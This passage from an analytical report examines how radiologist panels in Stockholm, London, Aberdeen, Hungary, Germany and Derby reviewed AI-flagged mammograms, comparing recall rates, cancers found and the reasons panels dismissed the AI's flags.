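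Cancers per flag equal the share of flagged women who were recalled times the share of recalled women who had cancer. For the radiologist that is 0.142 × 0.034, and for the AI it is 0.046 × 0.22. The AI's sixfold lead in the second factor shrinks to a twofold lead in cancers per flag because the panel recalled women flagged by the AI a third as often as women flagged by the radiologist.

A strict panel raises the positive predictive value of the flags it reviews, because it recalls only the most suspicious cases. Suppose the panel had recalled 263 of the AI-only cases instead of 86. The extra 177 women would presumably have had less suspicious images. If five of them had cancer (an invented figure), the total would be 24 cancers in 263 recalls, and the positive predictive value would fall from 22% to 9% even though the program had flagged the same cases.

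Strictness can't explain the whole difference, though. If the two groups had contained the same cancers, and the panel had been equally good at spotting them in both, recalling more women from one group should have found at least as many cancers there. Instead, the panel found 9 cancers by recalling 263 women in one group and 19 by recalling 86 in the other. These numbers are small, and a simple significance test on cancers per flag gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. Chance is not a serious explanation for the difference among examinations with two flags, where 61 of 632 led to a cancer diagnosis when the AI had agreed with one radiologist, against 9 of 629 when two radiologists had agreed and the AI had not.

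Some of the AI's advantage comes from detecting cancers still confined to the milk ducts, where the benefit of early detection is less certain. For invasive cancers only, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a positive predictive value of 13% for recalls prompted by the AI alone and about 3% for those prompted by one radiologist. When two readers flagged the exam, the value was 17.9% if one of them was the AI and 2.3% if both were radiologists.

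### The women the panel did not recall

The panel dismissed 1,800 of the AI-only cases and 1,595 of those flagged by one radiologist. None of these women had further tests as a result of the flag, so they all appear in the table as healthy. The panel's caution was a serious mistake if many of the 1,800 had cancer, but if almost none did, the panel selected well and the 19 cancers may be nearly all there were to find.

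Only follow-up can distinguish these possibilities. In the English figures used earlier, about 2 in every 1,000 women who were not recalled had a cancer diagnosed within three years. At that rate, three or four of the 1,800 would be diagnosed with one even if the AI's flags had no predictive value. To show that the flags had any, follow-up would have to find clearly more cancers than that, preferably at the spots the program outlined. The outline matched the biopsy site in all 19 AI-only cancers that the panel caught.

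Other studies suggest that some dismissed flags will turn out to be cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's program, tested on 115,973 English mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, flagged 25% of the interval cancers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* reports that a different program flagged 152 of 379 interval cancers at three other British centres. But these figures are shares of the cancers, so they don't show what share of dismissed flags were right.

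Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for interval cancers among the dismissed women. In its coverage of the 2025 paper, AuntMinnie described that analysis as still to come. Sweden invites women to screening every two years, so the follow-up would end just before the next screen. A slow-growing cancer that the panel dismissed might not be found until that screen, and a count of interval cancers alone would miss it.

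### Why the panel dismissed so many AI flags

The interpretation that got most attention is that the radiologists distrusted the AI. Lars Grimm (2025), a radiologist, titled his editorial on the analysis *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, and Lunit (2025), which has an obvious interest in the matter, announced a "trust gap". Some support comes from inside the hospital, where Dembrower conceded that colleagues had been sceptical at first, Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist*. Specialists in other fields also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the gullet for early signs of cancer disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases.

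The 2023 paper offers a slightly different explanation, in which colleagues matter more than the software. It suggests that panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" by knowing that two radiologists had already passed the images. That would be reasonable to take into account. But when only one radiologist had flagged a case, the panel also had two negative opinions, one from the other radiologist and one from the AI, and it evidently gave less weight to the AI's.

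The panel may also have had information that the program lacked. A spot that looks suspicious on today's mammogram is less worrying if it looked the same four years ago, or if a biopsy has already shown it to be harmless. Dembrower and colleagues write that nobody should rely on AI-only reading unless earlier mammograms and clinical information are taken into account. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an English study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable for cases with earlier images. If the first readers in Stockholm compared mammograms with earlier ones, as screening readers usually do, they had already discarded their own false alarms of this kind, whereas the AI's would have gone straight to the panel.

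This could justify many of the 1,800 dismissals, and it can be tested. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a Norwegian study of women with high AI scores who stayed free of cancer through two further screening rounds. Two radiologists reviewed their images, some with earlier mammograms and some without. A similar review of the dismissed Stockholm cases would show how many dismissals the earlier images explain.

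A simpler possibility, which the 2025 paper raises, is that the panel couldn't see what the program had marked, because the AI-flagged images may contain signs "less obvious for a radiologist". This is almost true by definition for the AI-only group, since two experienced radiologists had missed or dismissed whatever was there. Unlike a colleague at the meeting, the program could not explain its finding.

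False alarms could also have frustrated the panel, since only 1% of AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that detects bleeding in the brain, 22 of 65 respondents agreed that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits.

But a similar share of the radiologists' flags were false alarms. The table implies that each radiologist flagged 2,358 examinations on average, of which 181 led to a cancer diagnosis, or 77 per 1,000. The program flagged 3,002, of which 217 did, or 72 per 1,000. These rates are close even though the panel recalled fewer of the women the program had flagged and so had fewer chances to confirm that it was right. When only one reader had flagged a case, a radiologist's flag was less likely than the program's to lead to a cancer diagnosis.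 Fatigue with false alarms may explain why the panel was strict with the AI, but not why it was more lenient with colleagues.

That leniency is the oddest result. The panel recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. These women accounted for 46% of all recalls and 18 of the 235 cancers. The panel could see that the AI's score was below the threshold in each case, but it usually recalled the woman anyway if two colleagues had been suspicious. This is defensible because following the AI would have missed those 18 cancers, though it also led to 605 false alarms. The panel's behavior is the reverse of the automation bias that readers showed in experiments.

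Distrust of the AI probably played some part, but the data can't separate it from reasonable caution about the 1,800 dismissed cases. There is stronger evidence that the panel overrated its colleagues' suspicions compared with the AI's. The panel had effective authority over the cases it saw. It rejected 95% of the AI-only flags, and no rule or default pushed it to accept them.

### One radiologist plus AI, in the trial and afterwards

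The trial's main purpose was to test whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists. Because all three readers had assessed every woman, the researchers could work out what would have happened with any combination of them. They planned to test whether one radiologist plus AI would find at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists.

| First readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
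|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist plus AI easily met the test for non-inferiority to two radiologists, with 4% more cancers detected (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and 4% fewer recalls. The panel had 21% more cases to discuss, but these did not become extra recalls because the panel was strict. It may also have missed some cancers by being strict, which is why Dembrower and colleagues think the trial underestimates what the AI can detect.

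These comparisons use decisions by panels that knew all three readers' opinions. If AI replaced a radiologist, a panel reviewing an AI-only flag would know that only one colleague had passed the images, not two, and might be more likely to recall the patient. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's trial costs and had paid speaker fees to Fredrik Strand, the senior author, but according to the paper, the funders had no role in the design or analysis.

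The hospital made the change in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Imaging Technology News (2024) published Lunit's comparison of nine months before the change (July 2018 to March 2019) with nine months after it (July 2023 to March 2024). The recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, cancers found rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women screened, and positive predictive value rose from 16.9% to 22.1%. In a talk in September 2025, Dembrower reported a 26% fall in recalls and a 12.2% rise in cancer detection. These figures are encouraging, but the two periods in Lunit's comparison are five years apart, with the pandemic between them, and the staff and the women attending may also have changed. Neither set of figures shows how often the panel now recalls women flagged only by the AI.

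Dembrower said that the radiologist is "the lead and the decision maker" under the new arrangement. Radiologists do decide every recall, though most cases now close after a single human reading. Nicholls reports that the hospital's interest is now shifting to using AI as the only first reader. In the trial, this approach found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. A panel would still decide whom to recall, but at the trial's threshold it would see fewer than 6% of the mammograms, and no doctor would look at the rest.

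## Arbitration between a human reader and AI in two NHS centres

ScreenTrustCAD left open whether panels would take an AI flag more seriously if only one person, rather than two, had already passed the images. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested AI as the second reader with staff from two London screening centres. They also knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, so they could check the flags that the panels dismissed.

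The mammograms were old, mostly from 2016, and no decision in the study affected a patient. The researchers took 25,000 women from each centre, then excluded 4,354 whose images Google's AI program could not process (because of breast implants, for example) and 44 with inadequate records. They ran each of the remaining 45,602 cases through two versions of the screening process. The human arm used the opinions of the two people who had originally read the mammogram. In the AI arm, the program replaced the second reader. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers decided together whether to recall the woman. A group of 22 readers made 8,732 of these decisions, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Google employees co-wrote the paper, and a British public research award paid for the study.

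Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the original arbitration decision whenever the AI disagreed with the first reader. If there had been no arbitration, they used the original second reader's opinion, which in those cases matched the first reader's. When both readers had cleared a woman and the AI had flagged her, the simulated decision was therefore always to clear her, so a cancer that only the AI flagged could never count as found.

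### What the arbiters saw

The 22 arbiters had between 3 and 36 years' experience and read about 6,000 mammograms a year on average. Only one had used AI before. Google trained them as it would train a new customer's staff, with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the program's decision and whether the woman had cancer.

Each pair looked at the current mammograms, and any from the previous screening round, before seeing anyone's opinion. In the human arm, they then got a sheet with both original readers' opinions and sketches of any suspicious areas. In the AI arm, the sheet had only the first reader's opinion and came with copies of the images on which the program had drawn boxes. The program showed no scores, so a box that barely reached the threshold looked the same as one rated far above it. The program had not used the earlier mammograms.

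The arbiters therefore had a chance to form their own view before the AI could influence it, although they knew that a reader or the program had flagged every case. They also knew which opinions came from AI. Warren and colleagues could not hide this, and a real panel would know it too.

The conditions differed from a normal working day in other ways. Pairs worked outside their usual hours, in batches of ten cases. For 954 women, the sheet gave the original reader's opinion but not the location of the suspicious area. New pairs also arbitrated the human arm, so these conditions applied to both arms.

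### Fewer readings, more arbitrations

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings but increased the number of arbitrations, much more at one centre than at the other.

| | Centre 1, human arm | Centre 1, AI arm | Centre 2, human arm | Centre 2, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 (+142%) | 2,558 | 3,125 (+22%) |

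The number of readings falls by 46% if the count includes the women whose images the program could not process, since two people would still have to read those images.

The arbitration figures differ mainly because centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged. Suppose the first reader wants to recall a woman and a human second reader agrees. She goes straight to the clinic at centre 1, but a panel reviews her case first at centre 2. If the second reader is instead an AI program that does not flag her, the disagreement adds an arbitration at centre 1 but not at centre 2, where a panel would have reviewed her case anyway. Only the women whom the AI alone flags add to the arbitration work at both centres.

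The paper's percentages imply that about 750 women at centre 1 went straight to the clinic because the readers agreed in the human arm, but only about 360 did in the AI arm. This drop accounts for about 390 of the centre's 1,267 extra arbitrations. The other 880 or so came from a rise in the number of women flagged by at least one reader. Human readers may have agreed so often partly because the second reader, unlike the AI program, could see the first opinion. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the companion paper, reports that second readers could do this at both centres.

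At centre 2, human readers had already flagged more women, presumably because they knew a panel would review every flag. Replacing one of them with AI therefore added fewer flags. The centre also started with nearly three times as many arbitrations, so the same increase would be a smaller percentage.

The local rule also affected how many women were recalled. At centre 1, the final recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7% with AI, while at centre 2 it barely changed (4.1% and 4.2%). This is probably because fewer women at centre 1 bypassed the panel, which had more decisions to make when AI was used.

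Whether this saves staff time depends on how long an arbitration takes. Warren and colleagues count one arbitration as five readings and estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Those figures are hard to reproduce, since applying the same multiple to the counts in the table gives 33% and 34%, close to the 32% that the companion paper calculated for five centres. A saving of a third would still be large, but it may not help the most overworked staff. The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires anyone who arbitrates alone to be at consultant level, whereas radiographers can do ordinary readings. A centre that divides its work this way would save radiographers' time but use more of its consultants' time.

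The number of arbitrations also depends on the program's threshold, which the researchers had set separately for each centre using 10,000 older cases. In the winter of 2023–24, they ran the program at the same two centres without showing its results to readers, and it flagged far more women than they had intended. According to the companion paper, it flagged 11.3% at one centre and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had wanted to keep arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number, but centre 1 had nearly reached that limit (2.4 times) even in the study with old mammograms.

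### What overruling gained and what it cost

The next table shows how many women at least one reader flagged before arbitration and how many were recalled in the end. The counts are the paper's percentages multiplied by its numbers of women, with those for healthy women rounded to the nearest hundred.

| | Women | Human arm, flagged | Human arm, recalled | AI arm, flagged | AI arm, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
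| Cancer found at this screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 3,900 | 1,600 | 5,300 | 1,400 |
| Sensitivity | | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Sensitivity looks low because the study counts every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screen three years later. Many of these would have been hard or impossible to see on the first mammogram.

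In the AI arm, arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, but it also prevented the recall of 117 women with cancer whom the first reader or the AI had flagged. That is about 33 healthy women spared for every woman with cancer not recalled. In the human arm, arbitration spared about 2,300 healthy women and prevented the recall of 56 with cancer, a ratio of about 42 to one.

The panels still had reason to dismiss some flags. Without arbitration, the AI arm would have recalled nearly 5,800 women, about 13% of those screened, and fewer than one in 12 would have had cancer. With arbitration, it recalled about 1,800, and one in five had cancer. Among the women the panels dismissed, about 3% had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, so the panels were clearly choosing the more suspicious cases to recall. But 3% is well above the 0.6% among women whom neither the first reader nor the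 AI had flagged, so the dismissed flags still carried information, as they did in Norway's consensus discussions.

Arbitration also removed most of AI's advantage in detecting cancer. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm, but after arbitration it had recalled only nine more. The final difference in sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), so there may have been no benefit.

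The study's formal conclusion is that AI was non-inferior to a human second reader, meaning no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. That margin is generous for specificity, as Warren and colleagues partly concede. A five-point fall would have added more than 2,200 false alarms to the roughly 1,600 in the human arm. The AI arm actually had slightly fewer false alarms than the human arm, a much better result than the margin required.

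*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* (Nakai and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer gain from a smaller experiment. Five pairs of readers assessed 278 women, using a program fine-tuned on Japanese mammograms. AI as second reader raised sensitivity by 7.6% and lowered specificity by 3.4%. But almost a third of those women had cancer, whereas 93% of arbitrations in London concerned healthy women. With so few cancers, an arbiter who dismisses nearly every case will nearly always be right.

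### Why most of the cancers let go were found later

Of the 117 women with cancer who were flagged but not recalled in the AI arm, 24 had cancers that the original screening had found. Another 32 had interval cancers, and 61 had cancers found at the next screen.

This pattern follows partly from how the study sorted the cancers. A cancer counted as found at this screen only if the original readers and panel had recalled the woman, which is why the human arm has 352 out of 352. An interval or next-round cancer was one that the original process had missed or dismissed. The arbiters saw the same images and had similar training, so it isn't surprising that many of them made the same decision again. Some of these tumours may not have existed at the time of the original screen.

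The AI arm missed 24 cancers found at the original screen, but these misses can't be blamed on AI alone, because the human arm missed 26. The hospital's own panels had recalled all the women with these cancers years earlier, so two competent panels can evidently disagree about the same mammogram.

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 women, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. Warren and colleagues looked more closely at the 93, of whom 13 had cancers found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers.

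The share of AI flags that the arbiters overruled shows how well they could tell correct flags from false alarms. The AI drew at least one box for 94.3% of the women whose cancer was found at the original screen, or about 332 women, and the arbiters overruled 13 of these flags (4%). It also flagged about 105 of the women whose cancer appeared later, and the arbiters overruled 80 of those flags (76%). Among healthy women, they overruled 2,307 of 3,124 flags (74%).

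The arbiters were very good at keeping the AI's correct flags for cancers that people had already seen. AI was supposed to help with the cancers that appeared later, but the arbiters overruled it on these about as often as they did for healthy women, with no sign that they could tell the two groups apart.

### The AI was sometimes right for the wrong reason

Calling all 93 of these AI flags correct is misleading. The study counted a flag as correct if the woman turned out to have cancer, even if the program had marked a different part of the breast. Specialists who had not taken part in the arbitration had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and the researchers compared those locations with the AI's boxes:

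- In 36 women, the program had not marked the cancer correctly.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.

In the 36 women, the arbiters may well have been right about what they were shown. They saw nothing worrying inside the box and dismissed the flag, but the cancer was somewhere else.

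Recalling her might still have led to an early diagnosis, because an assessment clinic can find things that the mammogram did not show. But a negative result there can also give false reassurance. The German study *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* includes examples of both outcomes. A panel recalled two women only for harmless spots, and the clinic found cancers elsewhere with ultrasound or MRI. Five others, also recalled only for harmless spots, received a negative result and then developed interval cancers. Four of those five cancers had not been visible on the screening mammogram.

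The AI arm therefore missed at most 117 cancers because of arbitration. Excluding the 36 women with wrongly placed boxes leaves 81, and the clinic might not have confirmed cancer in some of those women either.

Earlier mammograms probably influenced many of these decisions. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. Arbiters reported that the earlier images changed their decision in about two thirds of these cases (the paper gives 65.7% in one place and 71% in another). An unchanged spot is usually harmless, and the Stockholm panels may have reasoned this way too, but a slow-growing tumour can also look unchanged.

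The extra boxes may also have distracted the arbiters, and seeing obviously wrong boxes gives an arbiter some reason to doubt the others. In the 93 cases, the program drew an average of 1.27 boxes in places without cancer, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer and 0.12 among healthy women.

### Would better explanations have helped?

Writing for Google, Xi and Golden (2026) say in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI in the 93 cases. They call for work to build experts' trust and make the AI's results easier to explain. Warren and colleagues similarly suggest that the program could state what kind of abnormality it had found, give a confidence value for each box, draw fewer false boxes and take earlier mammograms into account.

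Arbiters had limited trust in the AI. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and five chose one of the three higher options. Arbiters were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm, though the higher figure may only reflect their decision to overrule it.

Simply trusting the AI more would not have helped the arbiters much. If they had accepted a random tenth of the AI flags they overruled, they would have recalled about 230 more healthy women and nine more with cancer. For about four of those nine, the AI's box would have been in the wrong place.

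An explanation helps only if it makes correct flags look different from false ones. In the 36 women with misplaced boxes, a good explanation would have described a harmless spot and probably made the flag easier to dismiss. Better explanations might therefore have prevented a missed cancer in at most the other 57 women. The 24 in whom the program marked only the cancer were the most likely to benefit. Confidence scores may not be enough either. Panels in ScreenTrustCAD saw a score for each marked area and still dismissed 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged.

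Some distrust of AI is also useful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from AI. They corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or AI had read first (19.1% against 13.6%). But they also dismissed 13 correct AI flags, seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't.

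The German study suggests another way to use AI at arbitration: arbiters pick a suspicious spot and have the program score it. This avoids some of the problems with misplaced boxes, because the score applies to the spot the arbiters are discussing. The method worked better for some findings than for others. Among 900 women recalled for masses (distinct lumps), the number without any false alarm would have risen from 128 to 330, and the program would have dismissed two of the 135 cancers that readers had found. Of the 17 cancers it would have dismissed overall, 12 appeared as calcifications.

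However, no panel in that study saw the scores, so the results assume that arbiters would always follow the program, which the London arbiters did not always do. The German program could also give a high score to an examination with cancer for the wrong reason. In one woman, it missed an invasive cancer but marked harmless calcifications elsewhere, and scored the whole examination 9 out of 10 for suspicion.

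O'Hare reports for Imperial College London that Fiona Gilbert, who co-authored the London study, expects its arbitration results to help the British EDITH trial decide how to handle cases that a person considers normal but the AI flags. The trial has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

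## GEMINI in Aberdeen: senior readers review what AI flags

In a 2023 project called GEMINI, the breast screening service in Aberdeen kept both human readers and showed no one the AI's opinion until they had finished. In the London study, AI took the place of the second reader. GEMINI involved real patients, so a senior reader who agreed with the AI could call a woman back to the clinic.

### How a case reached the senior readers

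Two people read each mammogram, and the service paired inexperienced readers with colleagues who had at least three years' experience. If the two disagreed, a third reader decided. Mia, an AI program made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, scored the same images from 0 to 1 and recommended recall if the score passed a preset threshold. None of these readers could see Mia's results.

If the human readers recalled the woman, she went to the clinic regardless of Mia's result. If they and Mia both classed the images as normal, the case closed. Mia's result was revealed only when it was for recall and the human readers had decided against it. Two or three senior readers then looked at the case again, with up to three suspicious areas outlined in yellow, and decided whether to recall her. They came from a pool of five, each with at least five years' experience.

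Their instructions were to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with visibly suspicious findings. At the clinic, a clinician told each of these women that the AI had found an area that needed checking.

This order avoids the most damaging effect seen in the experiments on wrong advice, where readers missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. In Aberdeen, the senior readers saw only the cases that Mia had flagged, so an unmarked mammogram could not falsely reassure anyone.

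### Live results and simulated savings

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers 10,889 women. Ordinary reading found 106 cancers. The AI system, Mia, flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled, about one in eight of those screened. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. That is one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, a rise of 10.4%. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the rate for the centre's ordinary recalls (21.9%).

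Four of the 11 cancers had already been through human arbitration. In those cases, one reader had wanted to recall the woman, but the third reader had decided against it. If Mia flagged the same spot that had worried the reader who wanted a recall, the software brought an overruled suspicion back for review and did not find anything new.

Seven of the 11 extra cancers were invasive, but only one of those was grade 3, the highest grade. The other four were still confined to the milk ducts, and three of them were high grade. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) nevertheless describes most of the extra cancers as invasive and high grade.

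The live review increased the number of human readings by 6% if each of the 1,345 reviews is counted as one reading, but two or three people attended each review, so the real increase was between 12% and 18%. The widely quoted 31% saving comes from a simulation of a workflow that Aberdeen did not use, in which Mia also replaced the second reader on images that both it and the first reader classed as normal. That figure is based on one senior reader per review. With two the saving would be 25%, and with three it would be 19%.

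### Thirty seconds a case

A member of the study team timed the senior reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63%) | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 (27%) | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 (8%) | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 (1%) | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 (1%) | 5 | 0 |

The GEMINI paper treats this speed as a good sign, evidence that senior readers could "critically assess and quickly override the AI opinion". It notes that about 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. But these reviews settled the final decision, as arbitration does, and arbitration at this centre takes one to two minutes on average. Only 130 of the 1,335 timed reviews lasted a minute or more. The senior readers evidently spent much less time on a flag from Mia than arbiters usually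 spend on one from a colleague.

There are innocent explanations for the short reviews. The outlines showed the senior readers where to look, so they did not have to search the whole breast, and some flags marked trivial findings that are easy to recognise, such as a calcified artery. Reviews that ended in recall took longer, but that doesn't show that haste caused the dismissals, since worrying cases naturally get a longer look. Some short reviews also ended in recall, including those of three women with cancer.

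The reasons for the 1,290 dismissals are more informative than the times:

| Reason for not recalling | Share of dismissals |
|---|---|
| No notable change since the last mammogram | 53.6% |
| Marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcified blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion seen | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the area had found no cancer | 1.6% |

These figures help explain why ScreenTrustCAD's panels dismissed 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged. One possible explanation was that the radiologists couldn't see what the program had marked. In Aberdeen, that accounted for only about 31 dismissals. The senior readers nearly always saw something and judged it harmless, most often by comparing it with earlier images, which Mia did not take into account. That looks more like reasonable use of extra information than distrust of the software.

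The senior readers may still have been wrong in some cases, because a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the London study, about 3% of the AI flags that arbiters overruled were for women whose cancer was found after the original screen. The same share in Aberdeen would be about 40 women, nearly four times as many as the review helped. This estimate is rough because not all of those London flags had marked the cancer itself. The Aberdeen team published its results before the three-year follow-up was available, but it plans to count interval cancers.

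The senior readers had most of what effective authority requires. They examined every flagged case, had information that the software lacked, and could reject a flag without justifying it to anyone. If they did nothing, the earlier human decision stood. But they received the images and the AI's outlines together, so they did not form their own view first. They also knew that at least two colleagues had decided against recall.

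Longer reviews would have been practical. The timed reviews lasted about 12 hours in total over seven months, estimated from the midpoint of each time band. With two or three people present, that is 24 to 35 hours of senior readers' time for 11 cancers. A service could double the length of every review, perhaps by having the readers look at the images once without the outlines, and still spend only five or six hours of their time per extra cancer.

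### What the senior readers never saw

Mia's result was revealed only after a decision not to recall, so it could lead to extra recalls but never prevent one. The live review therefore raised the recall rate by 11.3%. The human readers recalled about 480 women, of whom roughly 380 did not have cancer. Mia may have classified some of those mammograms as normal, but the people making the decision had no way of knowing.

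The design also can't help a woman whose cancer both the human readers and the AI missed. Nobody reviews her images again, and she appears in the results as healthy unless the cancer is diagnosed later.

More than a third of the women who could otherwise have taken part had no chance of an extra review because Mia did not read their images. A software fault that ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, and Mia could not process those of another 1,260. These women had ordinary double reading, so they were no worse off than before, but the gain of one cancer per 1,000 applies only to women whose images Mia read.

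Whoever set Mia's threshold determined which cases the senior readers reviewed. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before the project started, but there was no time, and Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test at the same centre. A stricter setting would have sent the senior readers 896 cases instead of 1,345, and they would have found ten of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews led to ten recalls and found one cancer. Someone has to decide whether those extra reviews are worthwhile, and the senior readers can't do that by judging one case at a time.

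It is also hard to know whether the first two readers read less carefully because they knew software would check for missed cancers. In Aberdeen they found more cancers than in the earlier study (9.7 per 1,000 women against 8.0) and recalled slightly fewer women. The GEMINI paper suggests that taking part may have improved their reading, though pandemic delays to screening could also explain the extra cancers.

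### Hungary, Germany and Derby

A Hungarian screening provider had introduced the same arrangement two years earlier, using an older version of Mia. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe the rollout in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. At first, one senior radiologist reviewed the flags at one site. The provider then extended the pilot to four sites, where three radiologists each reviewed every flag and one of them made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. When routine use began in July 2022, one of the three reviewed each flag and decided alone. The radiologists each had at least 14 years' experience in mammography, and on average they read about 25,000 examinations a year, five times the NHS minimum.

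The radiologists recalled 22 women in the extended pilot, 13 of whom had cancer, and 48 in routine use, 11 of whom had cancer. False alarms rose from 9 to 37, though the number of flags was similar and the provider had raised the threshold in between. Losing the other two opinions may have made the radiologists less selective. Or they may have been unusually strict during the pilot, because a recall meant taking back a normal result the woman had already received. In routine use, women heard nothing until the extra review was over.

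Two other services tested AI as an additional reader and got very different results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 15,356 women in Germany. The readers could not see the output of the AI program, Transpara, until a consensus meeting attended by two readers and a programme director. In Derby, England, software ran in the background while two people read as usual, and a group of readers later reviewed the disagreements. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* gives the Derby figures.

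The table compares what reviewers did with women whom the AI flagged but the human readers did not. The German row shows the difference between the study's totals with and without AI.

| Service | Who decided | Flags reviewed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Two radiologists | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Aberdeen | Two or three senior readers | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |
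| Hungary, extended pilot | One radiologist, after three opinions | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 |
| Hungary, routine use | One radiologist | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 |
| Germany | Two readers and a programme director | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 |
| Derby | A group of readers | 1,135 | 1 (0.1%) | 0 |

The groups differ slightly because the Aberdeen and Hungarian rows include women whom one reader had flagged before arbitration dismissed the case, while the Stockholm and German rows do not. Even so, four of the six rows are similar, with 2% to 5% of flagged women recalled and about one cancer for every 80 to 120 flags.

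The German meetings recalled about four times as large a share of flagged cases as those in Stockholm and Aberdeen, but found only slightly more cancers per 1,000 flags (12, against 10 and 8). Fewer than 7% of these extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. The programs and the women differed, and the numbers of cancers are small, but this is some evidence that the stricter reviewers elsewhere were not dismissing many cancers that immediate further tests would have found. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI had flagged in Germany were of a type that usually grows slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. Human readers also caught 13 cancers that the AI had missed, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

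At Aberdeen's rate, the Derby reviewers should have found about nine cancers, but they found none. The one woman they recalled had normal tests. Perhaps the first two readers had missed very little, the software was poor (it failed to flag eight of the 91 cancers that screening found), or the reviewers dismissed some real cancers. The Derby radiologists concluded that the software was unsafe, and their counts show that it would be unsafe to let it read alone. But the lack of extra cancers reflects both the software's flags and the reviewers' decisions, and only follow-up of the other 1,134 women can separate their effects.

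### When juniors choose when to ask

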